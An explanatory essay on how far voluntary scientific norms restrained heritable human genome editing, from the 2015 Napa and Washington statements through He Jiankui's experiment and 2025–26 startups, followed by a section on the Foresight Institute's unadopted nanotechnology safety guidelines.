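A change made in a one-cell embryo passes into every cell that grows from it, including the eggs or sperm of the future adult. If the edit happens later or works unevenly, the embryo becomes a mosaic, with different DNA in different cells, so a clinic that tests a few cells cannot be sure what the others contain. The child and any descendants bear the risk without agreeing to it. The medical need is also small, because most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can have several embryos screened and choose one without it.

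### The agreement of 2015

On 24 January 2015 a group of American scientists, lawyers and ethicists met in Napa, California, to discuss what CRISPR might do to the human germline. The Innovative Genomics Institute's *IGI Bioethics Forum Addresses Concerns About CRISPR Research* lists among them Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had organized the Asilomar conference forty years earlier. Baltimore said in a Caltech interview, *Urging Caution During Genomic Revolution*, that the possibility of altering the human germline had worried him most.

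In March 2015, *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues) asked scientists to strongly discourage any attempt to make edited babies, even in countries with lax laws, while people discussed the consequences. It also called for an international meeting.

Weeks later Junjiu Huang, a stem-cell researcher in Guangzhou, published the first report of editing human embryos. His embryos could not have developed into babies, so he had not done what the Napa group discouraged. Leading Western journals had rejected his paper, partly on ethical grounds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018), but an obscure English-language journal in Beijing printed it. People the Napa group had never met clearly had the skill to edit human embryos.

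The international meeting took place in Washington that December. The national academies of the United States, Britain and China sponsored it, with Asilomar as the organizers' model. Baltimore chaired the organizing committee, which included Berg, Doudna and two Chinese scientists. In their closing statement, National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organizers declared it "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of germline editing, including clinical research, "unless and until" two conditions held:

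- researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues, after weighing the risks, the possible benefits and the alternatives;
- there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

Any such use would also need proper regulatory oversight. The committee judged that no proposal yet met these criteria and wanted people to reconsider the question regularly. Laboratory research on embryos could continue, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

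Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes* reported that Baltimore made clear the committee had declined to use the words "ban" or "moratorium". Some newspapers still called the committee's position a moratorium. A reporter excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) conceded that the academies had no regulatory power but thought scientists in most or all countries would very likely accept their moral authority, as they had in 1975.

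The comparison with recombinant DNA in 1975 was too hopeful. Biologists then observed a narrow halt on certain experiments, and a funding agency soon adopted their rules. In 2015, broad societal consensus was one of the conditions for using germline editing clinically, but nobody explained how to measure it or who would decide that it existed. A researcher who wanted to go ahead could therefore judge for himself whether he had met the conditions.

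### The dispute over the 2017 report

In February 2017 a committee of the US academies concluded in a longer report that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. The National Academy of Medicine's *U.S. NAS and NAM Presidents Issue Statement on the Second International Summit* later summarized these as a compelling medical need, a clear understanding of risks and benefits, stringent oversight, and enough transparency and public input. The committee admitted that the criteria were "necessarily vague", because societies, doctors and patients would interpret them differently. It relied on national regulation and voluntary professional guidelines, and did not ask for an international ban.

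The philosopher Françoise Baylis, who had served on the 2015 organizing committee, thought the academies had reversed themselves. In *Human Germline Genome Editing*, Baylis (2017) asked how they had moved the practice from "irresponsible" to "permissible" in fourteen months. But both committees opposed immediate use and allowed for the possibility of later use, and the 2017 committee cautioned that heritable editing was not ready for human trials.

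But the new criteria called for public input, while the 2015 statement had required broad societal consensus, which is much harder to obtain. The change in emphasis probably mattered as much. In 2015 the organizers told scientists not to proceed until certain conditions were met, while in 2017 the committee described the circumstances in which they could. Some of the committee's members were uneasy. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist on the panel, recalled in the SP Foundation's *For rules on creating CRISPR babies from edited embryos* (2019) that some of them had discussed the need for more detailed guidelines. They had not written any when He Jiankui began his experiment.

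### He Jiankui's experiment

The biophysicist He Jiankui had trained in the United States, at Rice University and Stanford, before Shenzhen recruited him with a reported $6 million in startup funding. He specialized in DNA sequencing and had published little on gene editing. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, by the journalist Jon Cohen (2019), describes a small meeting in California in January 2017 that Doudna had organized with William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford. He Jiankui spoke there about editing a gene called CCR5 in mice, monkeys and embryos that could not develop. He told the audience that creating edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior".

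Five weeks later, on 7 March, he asked a Shenzhen hospital for approval to create edited babies. In his ethics application, he cited the US academies' new report. MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* reports that he told the reviewers the academies had "for the first time" approved editing human embryos to treat serious disease. The academies had no power to approve anything, and he left out their warning that the method was not ready.

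He Jiankui's experiment did not meet the academies' criteria either. He wanted to disable the gene CCR5, which encodes a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, so that the children would resist infection. In each couple he recruited, the husband had HIV under control with drugs, and the clinic could already prevent him from infecting the embryo by washing his sperm. The embryos were healthy and at no unusual risk, so editing them met no compelling medical need. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, told him this and warned that he was risking the health of the child.

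Eight couples enrolled. By April 2018 a woman was pregnant, and in October she gave birth to twin girls. He Jiankui planned to announce the births early the next year, together with a published paper. But on 26 November 2018, the day before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, a reporter revealed the project after finding it in a Chinese clinical trial registry. He Jiankui then presented his work at the summit. A third child was born later. According to Zimmer, He Jiankui told The New York Times in January 2026 that all three children were healthy, but nobody has independently evaluated them.

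### The people who knew

He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening, including leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives and some people who had helped write the 2017 report. "He had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue,'" the Harvard geneticist George Church told Jon Cohen.

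Several people who knew of He Jiankui's plans objected, but only in private. William Hurlbut tried to dissuade him. Stephen Quake, who had supervised him at Stanford, also discouraged the experiment, then urged him to obtain the proper ethical approvals. When Quake heard of the pregnancy, he wrote back, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, told the same news, replied that he would rather not be kept informed. Michael Deem, who had supervised He at Rice, sat in on a meeting at which couples discussed consent. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a later report that Deem regularly received data on the research subjects. Deem's lawyers deny this.

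Lovell-Badge recalls in Greely's *Book excerpt from CRISPR People* that the organizers of the Hong Kong summit heard rumors only about a month before it. By then the twins had been born or were about to be.

*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some people who knew of He Jiankui's plans stayed silent because they were unsure what he really intended. Others could tell themselves that a hospital committee in China was responsible for deciding. It was also unclear whom they should have told. No formal channel for such warnings existed in 2018. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude et al., 2020) later proposed one.

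These explanations are understandable for 2017, when he had only a plan, but weaker after April 2018, when he was telling people about a pregnancy. Someone who learned of the plan early could have told the Chinese science ministry or a newspaper. The ministry suspended his work within days of the news in November, so an earlier warning might well have stopped it.

He also seems to have been open to influence from colleagues. He sought out eminent scientists, spoke at their meetings and posted a photograph of himself with Doudna on his blog. Disapproval was their strongest means of influencing him, but they expressed it individually, in emails and conversations that he could ignore. At the Hong Kong summit, Jon Cohen reports, Baltimore told him in person that scientists had failed to regulate themselves, and gave "a lack of transparency" as the reason. This put most of the blame on secrecy,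 although some sixty people knew the secret.

### The Chinese court

Shenzhen's Southern University of Science and Technology dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019, after provincial investigators reported that he had forged documents and evaded supervision. That December, a Shenzhen court convicted him and two collaborators of practicing medicine illegally. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. It had to use a general medical offense because China's existing rules against implanting edited embryos carried no criminal penalty.

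Scientists condemned He Jiankui, and he lost his reputation as a result. But they had not used their control over grants, posts or materials to stop him in time, and he lost his post only after the state had investigated. By the test used for the other technologies, the window for an international norm therefore closed by April 2018, about three years after the Napa article. That date is open to argument, because a reader who counts his dismissal as a penalty from the scientific community could say that the window stayed open. In some countries the window never opened, because legislatures had outlawed the practice long before CRISPR.

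### The 2019 call for a moratorium

Science News reported that the organizers of the Hong Kong summit called the experiment irresponsible but also thought it was time to set standards for future trials. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) renewed the call for an international forum and proposed a registry of experiments. Two weeks later, the heads of the US and Chinese academies also called for agreed standards. The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a critic of Asilomar's legacy, told Michigan Public (2018) that they had skipped the main question. He asked why one man crossing a line made it urgent to agree on how to cross it next time.

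In March 2019 Eric Lander, director of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, joined Baylis, Berg and fifteen others in calling in *Nature* for a moratorium. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2019) notes that they came from seven countries, and that their proposal covered only changes to sperm, eggs or embryos "to make genetically modified children". The proposal did not restrict laboratory research or the treatment of patients. They wanted each government to promise not to allow such births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries, justified the use openly and established broad agreement among its own people.

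Berg supported the idea, but Baltimore opposed it because he thought a fixed rule would adapt badly to a fast-moving science. Doudna also declined to sign, preferring strict conditions that would still allow responsible use. Other critics doubted that another declaration would restrain anyone who had ignored the existing ones.

That last objection applies to any unenforced rule, but it doesn't address what went wrong in 2017, when He Jiankui defended his plan by quoting a conditional sentence from the academies. If the academies had plainly ruled out all births for five years, he could not have told a hospital that they had just approved the idea. Lander's group also knew that scientists could not enforce such a promise, so they addressed it to governments, but no government adopted their scheme as proposed.

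### The reports of 2020 and 2021 and the 2023 summit

The US academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission to write more exact guidance. In the National Academies' *One Year After Hong Kong Summit, Developments in Human Genome Editing*, Victor Dzau, one of the academy presidents, said they did so because "so much is happening so quickly". In September 2020 the commission concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably, without unwanted ones, and could confirm this in the embryo. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child of their own by other means. That standard would have ruled out editing embryos to make children resistant to HIV.

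In July 2021, a World Health Organization committee published two reports on how to govern the field, recommending an international registry of trials and a confidential way to report unsafe or unethical work. Together the two bodies supplied much of what the 2015 agreement had lacked, including a precise technical standard and a way for worried colleagues to raise concerns. But their recommendations took effect only where governments and institutions chose to adopt them.

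At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organizers concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". Much of the meeting concerned treatments for living patients, including their enormous cost. The position on heritable editing had hardly changed in eight years, though it was now more explicit.

### What national laws prohibit

Most countries with relevant rules forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited it, though five of those allowed some exceptions. No country expressly permitted it. The other 21 had unclear rules or none on the subject.

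Laws on heritable editing differ between countries. Britain lets scientists edit embryos under license but forbids placing the edited embryos in a woman. Canada makes heritable editing a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, prohibits interventions intended to change the DNA of descendants, but it binds only the countries that have ratified it, and Britain and Germany have not. In 2021 China added a specific offense to its criminal law, closing the gap that its court had faced. Implanting an edited embryo there now carries up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

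The United States has no statute that directly outlaws edited babies. In December 2015, about two weeks after the Washington summit, Congress added a clause to the FDA's budget that forbids the agency to consider any application for a trial in which researchers create or modify an embryo with a heritable change. A trial may not begin without an application, so the clause works as a ban, but Congress must renew it each year. A separate rule restricts only federal funding, so in most states a company can legally edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, but it cannot legally use one to begin a pregnancy.

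### The companies

Commercial interest became public in 2025. That August Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur who had been in a relationship with He Jiankui, told NPR (2025) about a company she then called Manhattan Project. She wanted it to pursue edited babies "in the light, with transparency". Within months two rivals, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had also drawn attention. By late 2026 the field looked like this:

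| Company | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Preventive | Investigating whether embryo editing can be made safe |
| Origin Genomics | Founded by Tie in March 2026 to develop germline editing |
| Nucleus Genomics | Sells embryo screening, pays for academic editing research and hopes to sell editing later |
| Manhattan Genomics (formerly Manhattan Project) | Stopped work at the end of 2025 after its founders quarreled; returned its capital |
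| Bootstrap Bio | Closed in late 2025 for lack of money |

Preventive, based in San Francisco, has the most funding. Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*, reports that it raised $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Financial Times, as summarized by 凤凰网科技 (2026), also lists Altman as an investor. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund backs Nucleus, which charges $9,999 for its screening service and offers it through more than 165 clinics. Nucleus therefore already has customers to whom it could one day sell editing.

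The companies base their argument partly on price. A gene therapy for a living patient can cost $2 million or more, while some founders predict that editing an embryo might eventually cost about $5,000. Critics suspect that preventing disease is not the real goal. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, thinks many of the founders simply want to make improved babies.

None of them can legally offer an edited pregnancy in the United States, so they have looked for ways around the law. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* relays a report that Bootstrap Bio was considering trials in Honduras. Tie's partner at Manhattan said the two had fallen out over an entity Tie set up in the Cayman Islands. The Center's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that,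 for Origin, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. This route is doubtful because legislators wrote such laws mainly for people who are already seriously ill, and a state law does not cancel a federal restriction.

### The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025

In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argued that such editing was unsafe and that patients had no compelling need for it. The organizations were more specific about enforcement than the scientists of 2015 had been, asking for stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials. BioNews'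 *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force.

They repeated the call in November, after news of the startups. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) warned that commercial ventures could damage public trust in genetic medicine as a whole. The organizations have a commercial interest too, because the alliance's more than 400 members include companies that develop treatments for living patients. A scandal over designer babies would hurt those companies, which gives much of the biotechnology industry a financial reason to support a norm that a few small firms have a reason to break.

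Restricting materials would be much harder now than it was in 1974, because laboratories everywhere use the same editing supplies for permitted work.

### The Columbia experiment

In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported that it had edited human embryos with base editing, a newer method that changes a single DNA letter and nicks only one strand, whereas CRISPR cuts both. Egli had found in 2020 that cutting both strands could destroy a whole chromosome in an embryo. This time his team changed two genes, one affecting cholesterol and the other hemoglobin, and found no such damage. Most of the embryos were still mosaics, and nobody tried to start a pregnancy. *Nature* published the work in September. Štěpán Jeřábek, its first author, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the team had not set out to develop a way of modifying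 babies.

Alexis Komor, of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. If so, it was a different agreement from the one made in 2015, when the organizers expressly allowed such research as long as no pregnancy followed. Egli's laboratory had already edited embryos six years earlier. The next stage of the research, which includes looking for ways to prevent mosaicism, is a more serious concern because Nucleus will support it. Since the federal government will not pay for this work, private companies can help decide which safety problems scientists solve first.

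### Diffusion before commerce

The spread of skill explains the 2018 breach better than commerce does. By then researchers in many countries could learn CRISPR from published papers, and any city with a fertility clinic had people who could handle embryos. MIT Technology Review wrote of Huang's earlier experiment, "It could have been anyone. It was so easy." Doudna paid little attention to He Jiankui's talk in 2017 because Chinese groups had already reported similar work, one of them on the same gene.

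The spread of the technique only partly explains the failure. It meant that He Jiankui did not need money, materials or permission from the scientists who had made the agreement. But he had attended their meetings and confided in some of their colleagues, and the technique's spread does not explain why those who knew kept his secret.

No investor is known to have paid for He's experiment or pressed him to hurry, though he had commercial ambitions. In August 2017, two months after the first couples volunteered, he asked a consultant, Steve Lombardi, to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism", based in China or Thailand. In January 2018 he withdrew from the investor meetings Lombardi was arranging. Ferrell believed that He kept embryo editing apart from his sequencing company because it might harm the business. Officials had spent public money to bring He back to China, but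 there is no sign that they wanted edited babies.

Companies formed to sell embryo editing appeared only about seven years after the first breach of the agreement, so they cannot have caused it, though they could cause another.

### How well the norm held

Scientists have mostly kept to the agreement, judging by the number of births. More than eleven years after Napa, the three known children with edited genomes all come from one experiment. Secret births are possible. A scientist who wanted fame and a published paper, as He Jiankui did, would have come forward by now, but a clinic that wanted only paying customers might stay silent.

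It is harder to say how much of this restraint the scientists' agreement produced. Researchers have other reasons to hold back, since the procedure is risky, embryo screening serves most couples better, and many countries make it punishable by prison. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a geneticist in Moscow, announced that he wanted to edit embryos for couples with inherited deafness. Foreign scientists objected, but Russia's health ministry also called clinical use premature, and he did not go ahead. Most researchers had no wish to break the norm. Of the few who did, one succeeded while his colleagues argued with him privately, and the others have so far faced government opposition or run out of money.

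The best evidence for the norm's influence is that even the new companies publicly defer to part of it. One of them, Preventive, promises to show that embryo editing is safe before selling it, and not to lower its safety standards to save time. That promise covers the first of the two conditions from 2015 but not the second, broad societal consensus.

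## What happened to the safety guidelines written for nanotechnology?

The Foresight Institute, a California organization that promotes advanced nanotechnology, published safety guidelines for the field in June 2000. No major funder or company appears to have ever required anyone to follow them. The guidelines dealt mainly with machines that could copy themselves, which nobody could build at the time. Most nanotechnology funding went instead to chemists and materials scientists, whose products raised the more ordinary question of whether very small particles are toxic. Companies and governments wrote separate rules for those products, at first voluntary and later binding.

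### Drexler's proposal and the machines he feared

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced a wide public to his proposal for "assemblers", devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they joined in a planned order. Chemists usually mix molecules and rely on random motion to bring them together, whereas an assembler would move them mechanically, much as a factory robot fits parts together. Drexler later called this kind of production molecular manufacturing. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) recounts that he expected such machines to build almost anything without pollution, give people something close to immortality and make it possible to colonize the solar system.

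A machine that can build almost anything might also build a copy of itself. In one of the book's examples, each machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, so the number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours and one machine becomes about 69 billion. The growth stops only when the machines run out of energy or raw material, and Drexler feared that some might use living things as raw material. Freitas and Merkle quote his warning in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this scenario "gray goo".

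The nanoscale materials that companies sell are quite different from what Drexler proposed. They have parts less than about 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter) across, and manufacturers put them in sunscreens, semiconductors and stain-resistant trousers. They cannot copy themselves, but people may inhale them or absorb them through the skin, and some may pass from the blood into the brain. Even quite advanced work at this scale falls outside Drexler's proposal. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* excludes carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, the folding of DNA into chosen shapes, because neither allows programmable manufacturing of large structures.

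### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies, and its members discussed safety rules for more than a decade. In February 1999, Foresight and a sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, a few miles from Asilomar. Foresight's records list twelve participants, including Drexler, Peterson, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor. The 1975 Asilomar conference had been more than ten times as large and included many of the biologists its rules would restrict.

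The group revised its draft for more than a year. Jacobstein recalls in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that members were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when *Wired* printed a long essay by Bill Joy in April 2000. Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that people should not develop self-replicating nanotechnology. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) reports that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined him in calling for a moratorium. Foresight invited Joy to a workshop session in May 2000, where he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June.

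The guidelines did not ask anyone to stop work. Their authors argued that a ban obeyed by 99.99% of developers would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. They wanted to restrict designs instead, and their central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". They suggested several ways to achieve this:

- A machine could depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped.
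- It could rely on instructions broadcast from outside, so that its operators could stop it by ending the broadcast.
- Its designers could encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error scrambled the whole plan. A faulty copy would then fail instead of passing on a slightly altered design, which would prevent evolution.
- They could also program it to shut down on a set date, and make it keep a record of its copying.

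The guidelines had no working means of enforcement. They proposed that developers share molecular manufacturing technology only with people who agreed to the rules, that insurers give discounts to those who complied, and that anyone who refused lose access to patents and markets. The first idea resembles the conditions Stanley Cohen set for sharing his plasmid, but Foresight had no assembler to withhold. The drafters hoped that laboratory certification, surprise inspections and legal penalties might come later.

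The Foresight Guidelines cited NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines as a precedent and noted with approval that privately funded researchers had voluntarily submitted their plans for review. But those researchers had reason to fear lawsuits and a possible federal law, and nobody working on nanotechnology faced similar pressure to follow Foresight's rules.

Neil Jacobstein, who led the later revisions, turned the guidelines into scorecards in 2004 so that scientists, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He argued that professional ethics and cultural norms are at least as effective as law in preventing unsafe practices, but conceded that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". The workshop's participants had hoped that research funders would adopt the guidelines. Jacobstein's history of the revisions lists many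 reviewers, several conferences and an attachment to congressional testimony that included the guidelines, but no organization that adopted them.

### How nanotechnology came to mean something else

The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review ordered by Congress, explains that the initiative coordinates the agencies that award grants but awards none itself. At a 2005 workshop, Barbara Karn of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the initiative's definition of the field covered materials with at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometers, properties that change because of that size, and new structures built from clusters of atoms and molecules. Jacobstein noted that a definition based on size alone would include "most of chemistry". Researchers could therefore apply for nanotechnology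 money without any interest in assemblers. By 2005, Karn said, the initiative oversaw $1.2 billion in federal funding.

The chemist Richard Smalley was the initiative's best-known scientific advocate. He had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules made of carbon, and according to MIT Technology Review he directed a new $33 million nanotechnology center at Rice University. Smalley credited Drexler's book with starting his interest in the field, but he thought that assemblers were physically impossible and that talk of their dangers threatened public support for research. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

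Smalley gave two reasons, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine that controlled each of them would need many fingers. Those fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not all fit into the space. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them in the right place.

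Drexler challenged this in an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms would be held together by chemical bonds. Smalley answered that positioning larger pieces raised the same problem. A machine that used something like an enzyme, as living cells do, could do precise chemistry, he wrote, but known enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler replied that his factories would use conveyors and mechanical arms, not enzymes, to bring molecules together in chosen positions, and that this would prevent most unwanted reactions.

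Smalley was not persuaded. He accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

The letters settled very little. Smalley was right that Drexler had not shown that a wide range of reactions would work reliably, but he had not proved that they could not. Three years later, the National Research Council similarly found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the key ideas, so nobody could reliably predict what such factories could do. It recommended funding experiments linked to the theory. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) regard the quarrel as a missed opportunity for a divided community to work together on responsible development.

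Two days after the letters appeared, the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. It authorized about $3.7 billion over four years, less than 1% of it for the EPA. Its stated aims included American leadership in the field and faster commercial use of research results.

An earlier version of the bill would also have ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis (2004), a journal that took Drexler's side, reports that the final text replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures without a machine to place them. Chemists could already make structures this way. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had told a reporter that the group asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski,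 later said that scientists and Congress had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

The change probably mattered less than Drexler's supporters feared, because the National Research Council chose to examine the broader question anyway. The law also required it to consider whether the country needed guidelines for self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, encryption and defensive technologies. These were close to Foresight's concerns. But the committee's work on responsible development focused on the toxicity of materials that people were already making and using.

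### Rules for the materials on sale

Older safety rules often failed to distinguish a nanomaterial from a familiar substance with the same chemical composition. Vicki Colvin, a Rice University chemist, told the 2005 workshop that buyers of carbon 60, the fullerene shaped like a soccer ball, received a safety sheet that treated carbon as "nuisance dust". American chemicals law had a similar gap. The EPA had to assess new substances, but the law defined a substance by its molecular identity, which does not depend on particle size, so it was unclear whether a nanoscale form of an existing chemical counted as new.

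Early evidence suggested that the difference could matter. In two studies published in 2004, researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of carbon black, an ordinary fine powder. The results were hard to generalize because the nanotubes contained different metals and stuck together in clumps. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet rigorously assess the risk of engineered nanomaterials, but advised some precautions in the meantime.

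In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a detailed report on nanotechnology in July 2004. They wanted the government to set up a research program on toxic effects and to study the environmental harm from products, from manufacture to disposal. They also recommended that regulators treat chemicals in the form of nanoparticles as new substances. The government at first agreed that more research was necessary but gave no plan for it.

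Companies and officials then tried voluntary rules. In June 2007 the chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a Nano Risk Framework, which set out six steps for describing a material, assessing its risks throughout its life and deciding how to manage them. DuPont could require its own staff to use the framework, but other firms did not have to follow it.

The EPA had begun discussing a voluntary reporting scheme in June 2005 and launched it in January 2008. The agency asked companies to submit what they already knew about their nanoscale materials and invited them to help produce new safety data. By the end of that year, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials, and only four companies had agreed to help produce new data. The agency estimated that the reports left out about 90% of the different nanoscale materials probably on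 the market.

This weak response is not surprising, because companies lost nothing by staying silent, and reporting might attract questions about products they were already selling. Members of the public who took part in a 2005 study in Cleveland, Dallas and Spokane had already doubted that voluntary standards would be enough to manage the risks.

In February 2008 the European Commission tried to influence researchers directly by recommending a code of conduct. It asked them to take precautions, explain their work to the public and accept responsibility for its effects on society, the environment and human health. Governments, universities and funders could decide whether to adopt the code. It was closer to a set of professional norms than the reporting schemes were, but officials had written it, and it set no penalty for violations.

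Binding rules followed, first in Europe. A cosmetics law the EU adopted in 2009 has required companies to label nanomaterials in their ingredient lists since July 2013. Since January 2020, manufacturers and importers have also had to supply specific information on nanoscale forms of the substances they register under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. In the United States, an EPA rule issued in January 2017 requires companies to report certain nanoscale materials once, including known information on exposure and health effects. Unlike the Foresight guidelines, these rules applied to identifiable companies with products to sell, and governments could legally enforce them.

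Industry supported some safety research. The NanoBusiness Alliance had lobbied against the study of molecular manufacturing, but it joined companies and campaign groups in asking Congress for more money to research the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. Its members could benefit from a shared understanding of toxicity, which could help them sell their products, while a debate about gray goo could only frighten customers and investors.

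### Why the Foresight guidelines had so little effect

The guidelines may have come too early. The biologists of 1974 also avoided the Collingridge dilemma by acting early, but they postponed experiments that several laboratories could already do, while Foresight wrote rules for machines that might be decades away. Nobody could obey or break its most important rule, so researchers gained no experience enforcing it.

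An early rule can also address the wrong danger. Drexler, who originated the gray goo warning, called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). He and Chris Phoenix had argued in a technical paper that factories made of specialized machines would be simpler and more efficient than self-replicating ones, so nobody would have a commercial reason to build a runaway replicator. He now imagined such a factory as a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He still thought runaway replication was physically possible, but he was more worried about what people would choose to make, including powerful weapons that did not replicate.

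Drexler added that researchers studying molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. If so, most of the guidelines' technical rules covered a design that specialists were already abandoning when the workshop met in 1999. The 2006 revision reflected this change, explaining that a machine taken out of one of these factories would be as harmless as a light bulb out of its socket and that the main risks lay in the products. But it kept rules for replicators because terrorists might build them deliberately. Those rules would do little to stop terrorists, and Jacobstein admitted that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most guidelines.

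Another explanation is that outsiders wrote the guidelines. They had considerable technical knowledge, and Merkle testified to Congress, but they did not run the laboratories or grant programs that dominated the field. A researcher interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* called the molecular nanotechnology community "a fan club". Chemists who agreed with Smalley had no reason to accept safety rules for a machine they considered impossible, and accepting them might have suggested that the machine was worth worrying about.

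Better-connected authors could have won more endorsements, but these would have changed little in the laboratory. A chemist making nanotubes could have endorsed every rule about replicators and carried on as before. Rules on particle toxicity would have affected that work, but the 2000 guidelines dealt with toxicity only in general statements about public health and the environment.

Drexler's supporters put more blame on how government and industry promoted nanotechnology. The best evidence for their view is that the trade group lobbied successfully over the 2003 law and that Smalley was openly concerned about the initiative's funding. Federal agencies paid for much of the field and could have made safety rules a condition of their grants, as NIH had done. By supporting a broad version of nanotechnology and sidelining Drexler's, the agencies made it much less likely that anyone would make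 Foresight's rules a condition of funding.

However, the government had no established rules to push aside. The guidelines had been public for only about three and a half years when the law passed, and Foresight was still looking for organizations to adopt them. The New Atlantis also argues that politicians were willing to spend so much because they believed in Drexler's more ambitious vision. One congressman spoke of moving from miniaturization to "an age of self-replication". Promoters of the field therefore spread a version of Drexler's promises but gave little support to the safeguards he proposed.

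The guidelines failed mostly because of their timing, since even an enthusiastic government could have enforced them on almost nobody. They did not win even formal recognition because their authors were too distant from the funded field. State promotion and commercial lobbying increased that distance, but only after the guidelines' basic weakness was plain.

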